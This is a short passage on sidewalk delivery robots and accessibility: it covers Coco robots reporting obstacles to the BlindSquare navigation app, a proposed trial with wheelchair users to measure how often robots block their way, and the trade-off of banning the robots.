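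Delivery companies have also started to share what their robots record. Coco's robots can report obstacles, such as badly parked scooters, to BlindSquare, a navigation app for people who are blind or have low vision. The feature began in Helsinki and now works in four American cities. It could be useful, though Next City's account gives no figures on whether it has made users' journeys easier. The warnings also don't make the robots themselves easier to pass.

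A company could measure how a redesign affects wheelchair users without much difficulty. It could pay 100 of them to travel a route in each new city, count how often a robot blocked their way, and repeat the test after changing the robot. A drop from 20 to 5 would probably not be due to chance. A ban would prevent obstruction more reliably, but it would also end deliveries for people who find it hard to get to the shops, including some wheelchair users.
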